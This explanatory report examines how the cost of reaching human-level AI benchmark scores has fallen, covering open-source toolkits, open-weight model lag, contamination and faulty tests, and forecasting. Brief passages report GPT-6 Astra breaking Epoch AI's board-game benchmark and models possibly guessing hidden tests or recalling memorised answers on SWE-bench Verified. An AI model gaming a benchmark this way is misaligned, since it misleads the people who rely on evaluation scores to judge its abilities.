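The cost of the higher score fell just as steeply. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached about 90% for roughly $12 per task. The earlier estimates of $3,000 and $4,500 were 250 and 375 times as high. Most of this saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel. The o3 preview, on its high setting, had tried each task many times and combined the answers. A better model can reach the same score with far fewer attempts, which lowers the cost per task even if each attempt costs as much as before.

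ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has more complex puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a contest that year that limited how much computing each entry could use. The winner scored 24.0% at 20 cents per task, according to ARC Prize. Large commercial models, which did not have to meet the contest's limits, soon scored much higher. AI Stats' *ARC AGI 2* lists 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, and 75.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April. The groups of people ARC Prize tested averaged about 60%.

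The next version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces fixed puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments that an agent has to adapt to as it goes. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* again plots scores against cost per task, because ARC Prize regards efficiency as part of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra already has a perfect or near-perfect score on this version.

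## What have open-source toolkits and open models contributed?

Open-source toolkits and open-weight models have made it much cheaper to catch up with an older AI system. The toolkits are free software for building, training, running and testing models, and they remove most of the programming. Open-weight models remove most of the training, because anyone can download the finished weights. The leading developers use the same toolkits but keep their best models and much of their own software private. Nobody has measured how much sooner AI reached human-level scores because of open toolkits and models.

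### From hand-written code to ready-made parts

AlexNet's team had to write most of its own software in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky wrote the network's operations in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming graphics chips. The network did not fit in one chip's 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split it by hand across two chips and chose which layers would exchange data.

Training also needs a gradient for every weight, which measures how the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. If a model with one weight *w* predicts *wx* and the right answer is *y*, the loss could be (*wx* − *y*)², and its gradient is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*). AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers. Its programmers had to work out the gradients backwards from the last layer to the first, and a mistake in one layer would have made the gradients of every earlier layer wrong.

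Open-source frameworks took over the work of programming gradients and chip code. Theano, from the University of Montreal, derived the gradients from a record of the model's operations, a technique called automatic differentiation. Caffe, from Berkeley, supplied finished layers with their gradients already programmed. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch later replaced both. All four call routines that specialists have tuned for particular chips, so most users never write chip code.

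In 2010, Theano's developers reported that it ran common learning algorithms 1.6 to 7.5 times faster than rival software on an ordinary processor and 6.5 to 44 times faster on a graphics chip. Much of the speedup on the graphics chip therefore came from the hardware. By June 2022, PyTorch accounted for 62% of the public code for research papers and TensorFlow for 7%, according to MIT researchers Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell.

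The table compares AlexNet with a typical job today, adapting a pretrained language model to SQuAD. SQuAD is a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage.

| Step | AlexNet in 2012 | A reading test today |
|---|---|---|
| Model | design and program eight layers | download trained weights with Hugging Face Transformers and add a small output layer |
| Gradients | work out and program the formulas | PyTorch derives them |
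| Chip code | write it in CUDA | PyTorch calls tuned routines, such as FlashAttention |
| Several chips | split the network by hand | change a few settings in DeepSpeed or Megatron, if one chip is too small |
| Testing | write a script | run a shared test harness |
| Answering users | write a program | load the model into a server such as vLLM, if it generates text |

The new output layer only has to estimate how likely each token in the passage is to begin or end the answer. When Google released BERT in 2018, its developers reported that this adaptation took about 30 minutes on one cloud device with four chips. The adapted model scored 91.0 on the measure that gives credit for overlapping words, just below the human score of 91.2, although the two scores come from different sets of questions.

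That half hour used 2 chip-hours. Google had already trained the large version of BERT on 64 chips for four days, or about 6,100 chip-hours, and released it for free. The user therefore needed only about a three-thousandth of the total computing to reach a near-human score.

### What faster software saves

Large models need more memory for training than a single chip has. In a common set-up, each weight takes 16 bytes during training: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's records. A model with 7.5 billion weights therefore needs 120 gigabytes, and the simplest way to use several chips is to put a full copy on each. Microsoft's DeepSpeed divides all three parts among the chips, so with 64 chips each holds 1.9 gigabytes. NVIDIA's Megatron instead splits the calculations within each layer among the chips. In 2019, its developers trained a model with 8.3 billion weights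 on 512 chips at 76% of the speed that perfect scaling from one chip would have given.

The two tools let a team train a model that would otherwise not fit in memory, or keep more chips busy at once, but neither reduces the number of operations much.

FlashAttention speeds up attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the earlier ones. Ordinary code writes the full table of comparisons to the chip's large but slow memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the processor. In 2022, its developers trained the small GPT-2 in 2.7 days on eight chips, compared with 9.5 days for Hugging Face's convenient code and 4.7 days for Megatron's faster code.

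A chip's maximum speed limits such gains. The third version, from 2024, already reached 75% of that maximum on NVIDIA's H100, so no later version could make attention more than a third faster on the same chip without changing the calculation. The fourth version, from 2026, adapts the method to the newer Blackwell chips.

Software that serves models to users has a similar memory problem. A language model stores intermediate results for each token it has read or written, and older servers reserved enough memory for the longest possible answer. vLLM instead allocates memory in small pages as the answer grows, so it can serve more users at once. In its developers' 2023 tests, it handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, with the same delay.

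Reinforcement-learning libraries save time by running many copies of a game or task at once. On 16 processor cores, *ELF* (2017), Facebook's toolkit for game research, produced about 5,100 Atari frames per second per core, three times as many as the popular OpenAI Gym. Current libraries such as veRL do something similar for language models, using some chips to generate answers while other chips update the weights.

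Test harnesses save less computing, but they make scores comparable by fixing the prompts and the scoring, where small differences can change results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used Inspect, a free harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, for some of its tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

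Multiplying these speed-ups would not give the total speed-up, because they apply to different stages of the work and each developer chose which software to compare its own against.

### Has development become faster?

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell summarise interviews with 23 people who build machine-learning systems, all of whom called open-source software crucial to their work. The interviewees described quicker experiments, common tools that newcomers can learn once, and online communities that answer questions. PyTorch also made some designs easier to conceive, because it runs a model line by line like an ordinary program. The full study, Langenkamp and Yue's *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, is qualitative, so it does not estimate the time saved.

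Better evidence is scarce. *The Invisible Hand of AI Libraries* (2026), which proposes a study of open-source projects that adopt AI libraries, found no earlier research on the effects of a broad range of such libraries.

TensorFlow and PyTorch spread in the second half of the 2010s, just as AI began to match human scores within a year or two of a benchmark's release. This timing doesn't show that the toolkits caused the faster progress, because chips, budgets and the number of researchers grew over the same years. To estimate the toolkits' effect, researchers would have to give comparable teams the same task with and without the toolkits, or compare fields that got good tools at different times.

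Toolkits may also have changed what people work on. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell contrast PyTorch, which has full-time engineers and online answers to most problems, with Fast Downward, an automated planning tool that users had to configure by hand. In 2022, more than 15,000 job advertisements on Indeed mentioned deep learning, while 8 mentioned automated planning. Deep learning's better results probably explain much of that difference, but easy tools would have added to it. If so, benchmarks that suit neural networks were passed sooner partly because toolkits drew people away from other methods.

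### Repeating AlphaGo Zero

The time from publication to replication shows more concretely what shared software can do. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) reports that attempts to replicate the original AlphaGo failed, partly because outsiders could not easily get enough records of expert games. In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which needed no such records. DeepMind described the method but did not release the code or trained weights.

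About a week later, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a free program that followed the description. He estimated that repeating the training would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so volunteers ran the program at home and sent their self-play games to a central server, which trained the network. Running it still used electricity that someone had to pay for. A computer that draws 200 watts would use about 3 million kilowatt-hours in 1,700 years, which would cost about $450,000 at 15 cents each.

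A sister project repeated AlphaZero's results in chess. DeepMind had reported training AlphaZero for nine hours on thousands of its own chips. The volunteers started in late 2017, and their program beat its first grandmaster in April 2018. By February 2019 it could win a cup against the best conventional chess programs. Tanksley and Wunsch think, though they did not measure it, that released code and weights would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. Some effort was clearly wasted, since bugs slowed learning during the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's run, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) points out.

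| Program | Training compute | What it built on |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, DeepMind | about 41 years on one Google TPU | AlphaGo Zero |
| ELF OpenGo, Facebook | about 74 years on one V100 chip | DeepMind's published method |
| Leela Zero, volunteers | unknown; at least ten times KataGo's for equal strength | the same method, plus games by ELF OpenGo's networks |
| KataGo, David Wu | about 1.4 years on one V100 chip | the same method, plus ideas from at least three open projects |

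At $3 per chip-hour, ELF OpenGo's training would cost about $1.9 million and KataGo's about $37,000. KataGo's figure covers one successful run by Wu, who could study several earlier attempts. He followed Leela Zero in starting with a small network and enlarging it, and an older Facebook program in predicting the opponent's reply. He also tested KataGo against the published networks of ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Leela Zero's total training cost is unknown because Wu did not count the training games it took from ELF OpenGo.

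Wu then published KataGo's code and networks. Several people used the code to train a program from scratch to strong amateur level within days on a single chip. Others can skip training by using the published networks. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Tencent's PhoenixGo also comes with a trained network.

Once the Go community could reach the old level of play with less compute, it also used the savings to train stronger networks. KataGo's first run took 513 chip-days, but by the time *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) was published, KataGo's later networks had taken over 15,000, about 29 times as many.

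### Reasoning models for less than $500

Three very cheap reasoning projects appeared in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that competed with OpenAI's o1. All three started from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens.

Training a model with 32.5 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula (6 × weights × tokens). On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rent for $3 an hour, this would cost about $7.3 million.

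| Project | Reported final run | Base model | Estimated cost of the base | Source of worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (Berkeley) | about $450 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | $7.3 million | 17,000, mostly from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ |
| TinyZero (Berkeley) | under $30 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | $700,000 | none |
| s1 (Stanford and others) | 7 chip-hours, or about $21 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | $7.3 million | 1,000, from Google's Gemini |

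Sky-T1 came out ten days before DeepSeek-R1 and did not build on it. TinyZero did copy DeepSeek's approach, in which a model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. But it was trained on narrow tasks, such as combining a few numbers to reach a target, so the $30 spent on it did not produce a general reasoning model.

The s1 team had Gemini write solutions to about 59,000 questions, then kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Training on those raised the score on the 30 AIME problems of 2024 from 27% to 57%. On MATH-500, where the original model could already solve most of the problems, the score rose from 84% to 93%. The $21 does not include the cost of training Gemini, generating the 59,000 solutions or paying the people who chose among them.

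DeepSeek-R1 builds on an existing model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million for training V3.

The small figures are still right for a team that can download Qwen2.5, because the download is free and Alibaba doesn't have to train the model again. They would be badly misleading as an estimate of what it takes to build a reasoning model without using anyone else's work.

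### How far behind are open-weight models?

By one measure, the best open-weight model was three months behind the frontier in early December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which scores models on a common scale over time. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

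Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Lags at release therefore understate how far behind users of open models are on an average day. They also follow no clear trend. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports the average lag across every day from January to late May 2026. It uses a lenient test, in which an open model has caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a strictly higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the lag from four months to six, which is probably closer to what most people mean by catching up. The average gap was 8 points, which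 the best models take about seven months to gain at the recent pace of 14 points per year.

Public benchmarks may flatter open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, from June 2026, point the same way:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
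|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, or the questions may leak into training data. Another possible explanation is saturation, since GPQA Diamond has little room left to show a difference between models. Converting the scores to odds reduces this problem. Claude Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both the public and private programming tests, so this comparison gives no evidence that the public test overstated GLM-5.2's ability. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times GLM-5.2's on the private one. With only one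 private programming test, it is hard to tell which comparison is typical.

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In a separate evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

The lag is also fairly long in cybersecurity. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 4–7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October. Kimi K3's release led Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, to suggest that the overall gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

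The evidence from 2026 supports a lag of roughly three to eight months for open models, with the shorter figures coming from broad public indexes. These comparisons all use released models, but companies often have stronger ones in-house, so open models are further behind the true frontier.

### What followers still have to pay for

Suppose free software saves a team $2 million worth of programming. A project like Sky-T1, which cost $450 to train, could not have happened without that software. For a developer spending $100 million on a training run, the same saving is 2% of the budget. Tools such as FlashAttention save a proportion of the computing rather than a fixed amount, so they help the largest developers as well.

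Open releases also leave out much of what went into them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none described its training data as fully as the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Other developers can run or adapt such a model but can't repeat its training. Closed developers share even less. OpenAI's rewritten low-level code, for example, lowers its own serving costs but not those of companies hosting other models.

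Running a free model still takes expensive hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take fourteen 80-gigabyte chips just to store. Smaller models need much less memory, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within about a year.

In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named difficult deployment. Only 17% complained that the models were not good enough. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production than those with closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to missing tools, though teams that choose open models may also have smaller budgets or harder requirements.

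### Coding agents as toolkit builders

AI agents now do some of the engineering work that toolkits were made to save. CAISI's PortBench measures this directly by having a model rewrite a working program in another programming language and running hidden tests on the result. Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 80% of the tests and GLM-5.2 passed 42%. Rewriting a working program is easier than rebuilding AlphaGo Zero from a paper, but much of the work in replicating a system is this kind of rewriting.

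Work inside the companies also shows signs of speeding up. Epoch AI found that contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Better agents could explain the rise, but so could more experienced staff or a change in what the project needed.

In the best-known randomised trial, by contrast, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks, and those done with AI took 19% longer. The trial used tools from early 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about late 2026. A new trial would be hard to run because many developers no longer want to work without agents.

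Agents that can rebuild software from a description would make private code less of an advantage for the leading laboratories. They would do less to help laboratories that are behind get the leaders' training data or the money for chips.

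## Does a cheaper score mean cheaper human-level ability?

The price of human-level ability is falling, but probably more slowly than the price of benchmark scores. Human baselines can be too low, models can learn a benchmark's questions in training, and an answer that passes a test may still be unusable. A generous allowance for the last two problems reduces the price fall from 13× per year to about 8×. That figure covers only the cost of running the model, not the cost of checking its work.

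### When the human score is too low

A weak human baseline lets a model reach "human level" with a lower score, which costs less to achieve. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered a sample of 100 questions while systems took the full test, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* For BoolQ, the task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, the sample was 3% of the test. A human score of 89.0% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, and the five leading systems beat that score by at most 3.4 points.

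Pay varied widely too. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, which may have made them less careful. Wrong official answers can also lower human scores more than model scores, because a model trained on thousands of similar questions can learn patterns in the official answers. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a good substitute for shampoo, but the official answer says that washing your hair with it is bad, so a careful reader would be marked wrong.

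A human baseline can also be low because the people tested are working outside their field. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 already outscored skilled people from other fields, so using them as the baseline would have put AI above human level from the start.

*HumanVQA* measures how much human scores depend on viewing conditions. Its 153 participants answered questions about pictures from ten benchmarks, and the conditions changed from one block of questions to the next. When people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they scored 66.9%. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they scored 81.0% on the same pictures and questions. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the lower score and only 6 beat the higher one.

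Even the higher score is not the best that people can do. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, participants with unlimited time scored 60.6% when each question had two options, and guessing would score 50%. The published human score is 98.95%. The participants saw each picture at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see.

*HumanVQA* recommends showing people the question first, giving them the same options and scoring as the models, and letting them zoom in when details matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe what resources people could use and how the human test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical.

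Model scores depend on test conditions as well. The Decoder describes Epoch AI tests in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond under different settings. The best-known price example uses a threshold of 75% on that benchmark, so the same model could pass or fail depending on the settings.

An inaccurate human baseline changes the date at which human-level performance becomes affordable, but it has little effect on how fast the price of a fixed score falls. Suppose the true human level costs ten times as much to reach as the published one. If prices fall 13× per year, the true level comes within any given budget about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 13 years) after the published one. That delay matters to somebody deciding whether to use AI this year, but it is a small correction to a trend that runs over several years.

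### Questions a model has seen before

Contamination lowers the apparent cost of a score because remembering an answer takes less ability, and often fewer tokens, than working it out. Suppose a cheap model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. It gets that quarter right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 70%. Someone who buys access to the model because of that score will find that it solves only 60% of new questions.

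Training to the test has a similar effect, even when no questions have leaked. A developer can generate thousands of practice problems in a benchmark's style and train a small model on them. This raises the cost of training the model but not of running it. What the model learns may not extend far beyond that style of problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists misaligned incentives and gaming among the systemic flaws of current benchmarks.

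Estimates of catch-up cost likely overstate how fast prices fall, because they compare an old model with a newer, cheaper one and so rely on old tests. A public test tends to spread across the web as it ages, so later models are more likely to have been trained on it. If contamination raised all scores by the same amount, it would hardly affect the rate at which prices fall.

### SWE-bench Verified

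SWE-bench Verified has had both contaminated and faulty questions. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed. Hidden tests then check whether the model has fixed the bug without breaking anything else.

Some of those tests rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

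By early 2026 the record had slowed, rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them:

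| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| tests demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% |
| tests check for features the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate, even though OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited. If passing a faulty task required inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 87.1% in the US government's tests, so it either had inside information about a few of those tasks or guessed what the hidden tests checked for.

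OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the real project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description in some cases. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

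This proves exposure but doesn't show how much it raised the scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the near-impossible tasks from memory, that would account for 6.2 points. Memory could also have helped on ordinary tasks, so the effect could be larger. The faulty tests, however, lower scores by marking correct repairs as wrong.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaned-up set of tasks.

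Some benchmarks outside coding also have many faults. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics questions. Epoch AI believes most of the flags are correct. In October, it also began publishing reviews of other organisations' benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced this in *The Epoch Brief* and mentioned that GPT-6 Astra had found a way to break Epoch AI's own board-game benchmark.

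Errors of this kind distort price trends less than the scores themselves. If a third of the questions are unanswerable, they are unanswerable for both the old model and the new one, so the comparison between their costs still holds. It fails only if the newer model has learned the faulty answers.

### How much do scores drop on fresh questions?

A model that mostly recalls facts can score far lower on questions it didn't see in training. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* cites a test of BART, an early language model, on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up. BART got 76% on questions it had seen in training, but less than 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

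That is an extreme case from a small model, and current models do much better on unfamiliar questions. The comparison of open and closed models in the previous section is a more useful measure. Open models trailed closed models by about four months more on benchmarks with private questions than on those with public ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by that much.

At 13× per year, the cost falls by a factor of 13^(4/12), or about 2.4, in four months. A buyer who chooses a cheap open model by its public scores may therefore have to pay about 2.4 times as much to get the same performance on private questions. This estimate is rough because it treats open models as a stand-in for cheap ones and can't detect whether closed models also do better on public tests than they should.

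A new benchmark may still contain old questions. *Measuring what matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that 38% of them reused existing benchmarks or exams. Only about half came with reasons to think they measured what they were meant to. Keeping questions private prevents most of the leakage, but it doesn't appear to delay saturation.

### Are cheap models brittle?

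Epoch AI suggested in February 2026 that part of the fall in prices could be an artefact of benchmarks. It argued that heavily distilled models seem to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to fail more easily when a task changes. It also expects that below some size, a model cannot have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developer distils it. The claim is plausible because a small student model has limited capacity and may learn mainly what its developer tests. But Epoch AI offered no data for it.

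In 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 32% on FrontierMath with a programming tool, yet was nowhere near good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a reply, a commenter from Epoch AI wrote that its own run had given o3-mini only 11%, and that the higher scores may have needed extreme amounts of computing or other help. If so, the model was less capable than the 32% suggested, and that score was not cheap to reach.

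More recent evidence comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Its FrontierCode benchmark uses criteria from the maintainers of open-source projects, the people who decide which changes to accept. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on the old version and on a new, harder one:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
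| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |

The six models' scores spanned less than eight points on the old version and almost 22 on the new one. Someone who picked the cheapest model based on the old scores could have found it much worse than expected.

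Brittleness is only one explanation. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, so the larger tasks may have revealed differences that the old version was too easy to show. The cheapest models' scores also did not collapse on the new version, where Cognition found that models from the low-priced Luna, Haiku and Sol lines still gave the best scores available for little money. A proper test would compare a cheap model and an expensive one that scored equally on an old benchmark, using new tasks of the same difficulty.

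### From a passing answer to usable work

Project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests, according to METR (2026). METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI contributions and say whether they would accept them, The Decoder reports.

Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review human-written fixes and adjusted for how often they rejected those. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI-written fixes was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, according to a summary by daily.dev. Some of the AI's changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug.

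METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the change after a first review. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current models are much better. The study also found that the quality maintainers saw may have improved more slowly than the benchmark scores did. This finding is weaker, but it bears more directly on price trends.

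Recent tests on company code suggest that a gap remains. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private code that the firm licensed from businesses, such as calculating taxes or moving customers to a new system. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 38.8% of its attempts. With only ten tasks, a different set could easily have moved that figure by 15 points.

Failed attempts and human checking both add to the cost of usable work. Let *a* be the price of one attempt, *r* the share of attempts that pass automatic tests, *h* the cost of a human review, and *u* the share of reviewed work that the reviewer accepts. If a person reviews only what passes the tests, then:

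cost per usable result = (*a* + *r* × *h*) / (*r* × *u*)

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and 60% of attempts pass. An engineer paid $60 an hour takes 15 minutes per review and accepts half of the attempts that pass. The table shows what happens when some of these numbers improve.

| Change | Cost per usable result |
|---|---|
| none | $33.33 |
| attempts become 13× cheaper | $30.26 |
| the engineer accepts 90% of passing work | $18.52 |
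| both of the above | $16.81 |
| attempts become 13× cheaper and reviews 10× cheaper | $3.26 |

Cutting the model's price thirteenfold saves this buyer only 9%, because nearly all of the money goes to the engineer. Better work from the model saves 44% even at the old price. The formula also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If a model made the same mistake each time, retries would not help, and the buyer would pay more than the formula gives.

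These sums matter less where checking is cheap. A program can check the answer to many mathematics problems at almost no cost, so a cheaper model lowers the total cost. The total cost is hard to measure, and Zhu withdrew an early estimate of the price per completed task.

Machines may also take over some of the checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. The lowest price at which a model finds half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. In July 2026 the best model found 99% of the errors in papers that each contained only one. That measure doesn't count false alarms, though, and a person has to check each one.

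### What carries over to new problems

The same study provides some of the best evidence that ability itself has become cheaper. Its benchmark appeared in 2026, so earlier models could not have trained on it, yet the price of a fixed result fell much faster than the 13× per year found on older tests. However, the benchmark covers one narrow skill, and prices tend to fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score.

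Costs have fallen more slowly on FrontierMath's unpublished problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about 3× in eight months, or 5.2× per year. OpenAI supports the benchmark and made both models, so it isn't a fully independent test.

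Models have also proved mathematical results that were open problems. Memorisation cannot explain this, because no training set could have contained the proofs. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes an exercise in which mathematicians graded AI answers to research problems. According to Lauren Williams, a few solutions were correct and novel, with proofs very different from the human authors' own. Others were correct but strange or clunky, a milder version of the problem that METR's maintainers found in code.

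But the strongest models produce most of these proofs. The proofs show that those models' high scores reflect real ability, but they are little evidence of whether a small model that matches the benchmark score of last year's leading model can do everything that model could.

### How large a discount?

Two of the objections can be roughly quantified. The gap between public and private tests adds a factor of about 2.4. METR found that half of passing work is unusable, which doubles the cost of each usable result. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 4.7.

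How much this slows the trend depends on when the inflation arose. If scores were just as inflated three years ago, the rate at which prices fall would not change. In the worst case, the whole factor of 4.7 built up during those three years. Prices for a fixed score fell 13-fold a year, or about 2,200-fold over the three years, so the price of the ability behind it would have fallen about 470-fold. That is about 7.8-fold a year, a halving time of about four months instead of three.

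At the lower published rate of 5× per year, four months correspond to a factor of only 1.7, and the same calculation gives about 3.3× per year.

The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because older models also wrote code that passed tests but was not fit to use. But both factors come mainly from programming and from tests with clear answers. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in much real work, tasks depend on one another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Nobody has measured how fast the cost of that kind of work is falling, so there is no basis for choosing a discount for it.

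## How far can the trend be extrapolated?

Scores that AI has already reached will very probably keep getting cheaper over the next year or two, though more slowly the longer ago AI first reached them. AI will probably also keep reaching human-level scores on new benchmarks within a few years of their release. It is much riskier to assume that AI will progress at the same pace on all human work, because the measured trends come mainly from tasks that a program can check.

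### How past forecasts turned out

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, but Google's Minerva model passed 50% in June 2022. They also underestimated progress on MMLU. Progress was slower than they expected on a third benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could correctly label images altered to fool them.

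Ajeya Cotra of METR made a more recent forecast about time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
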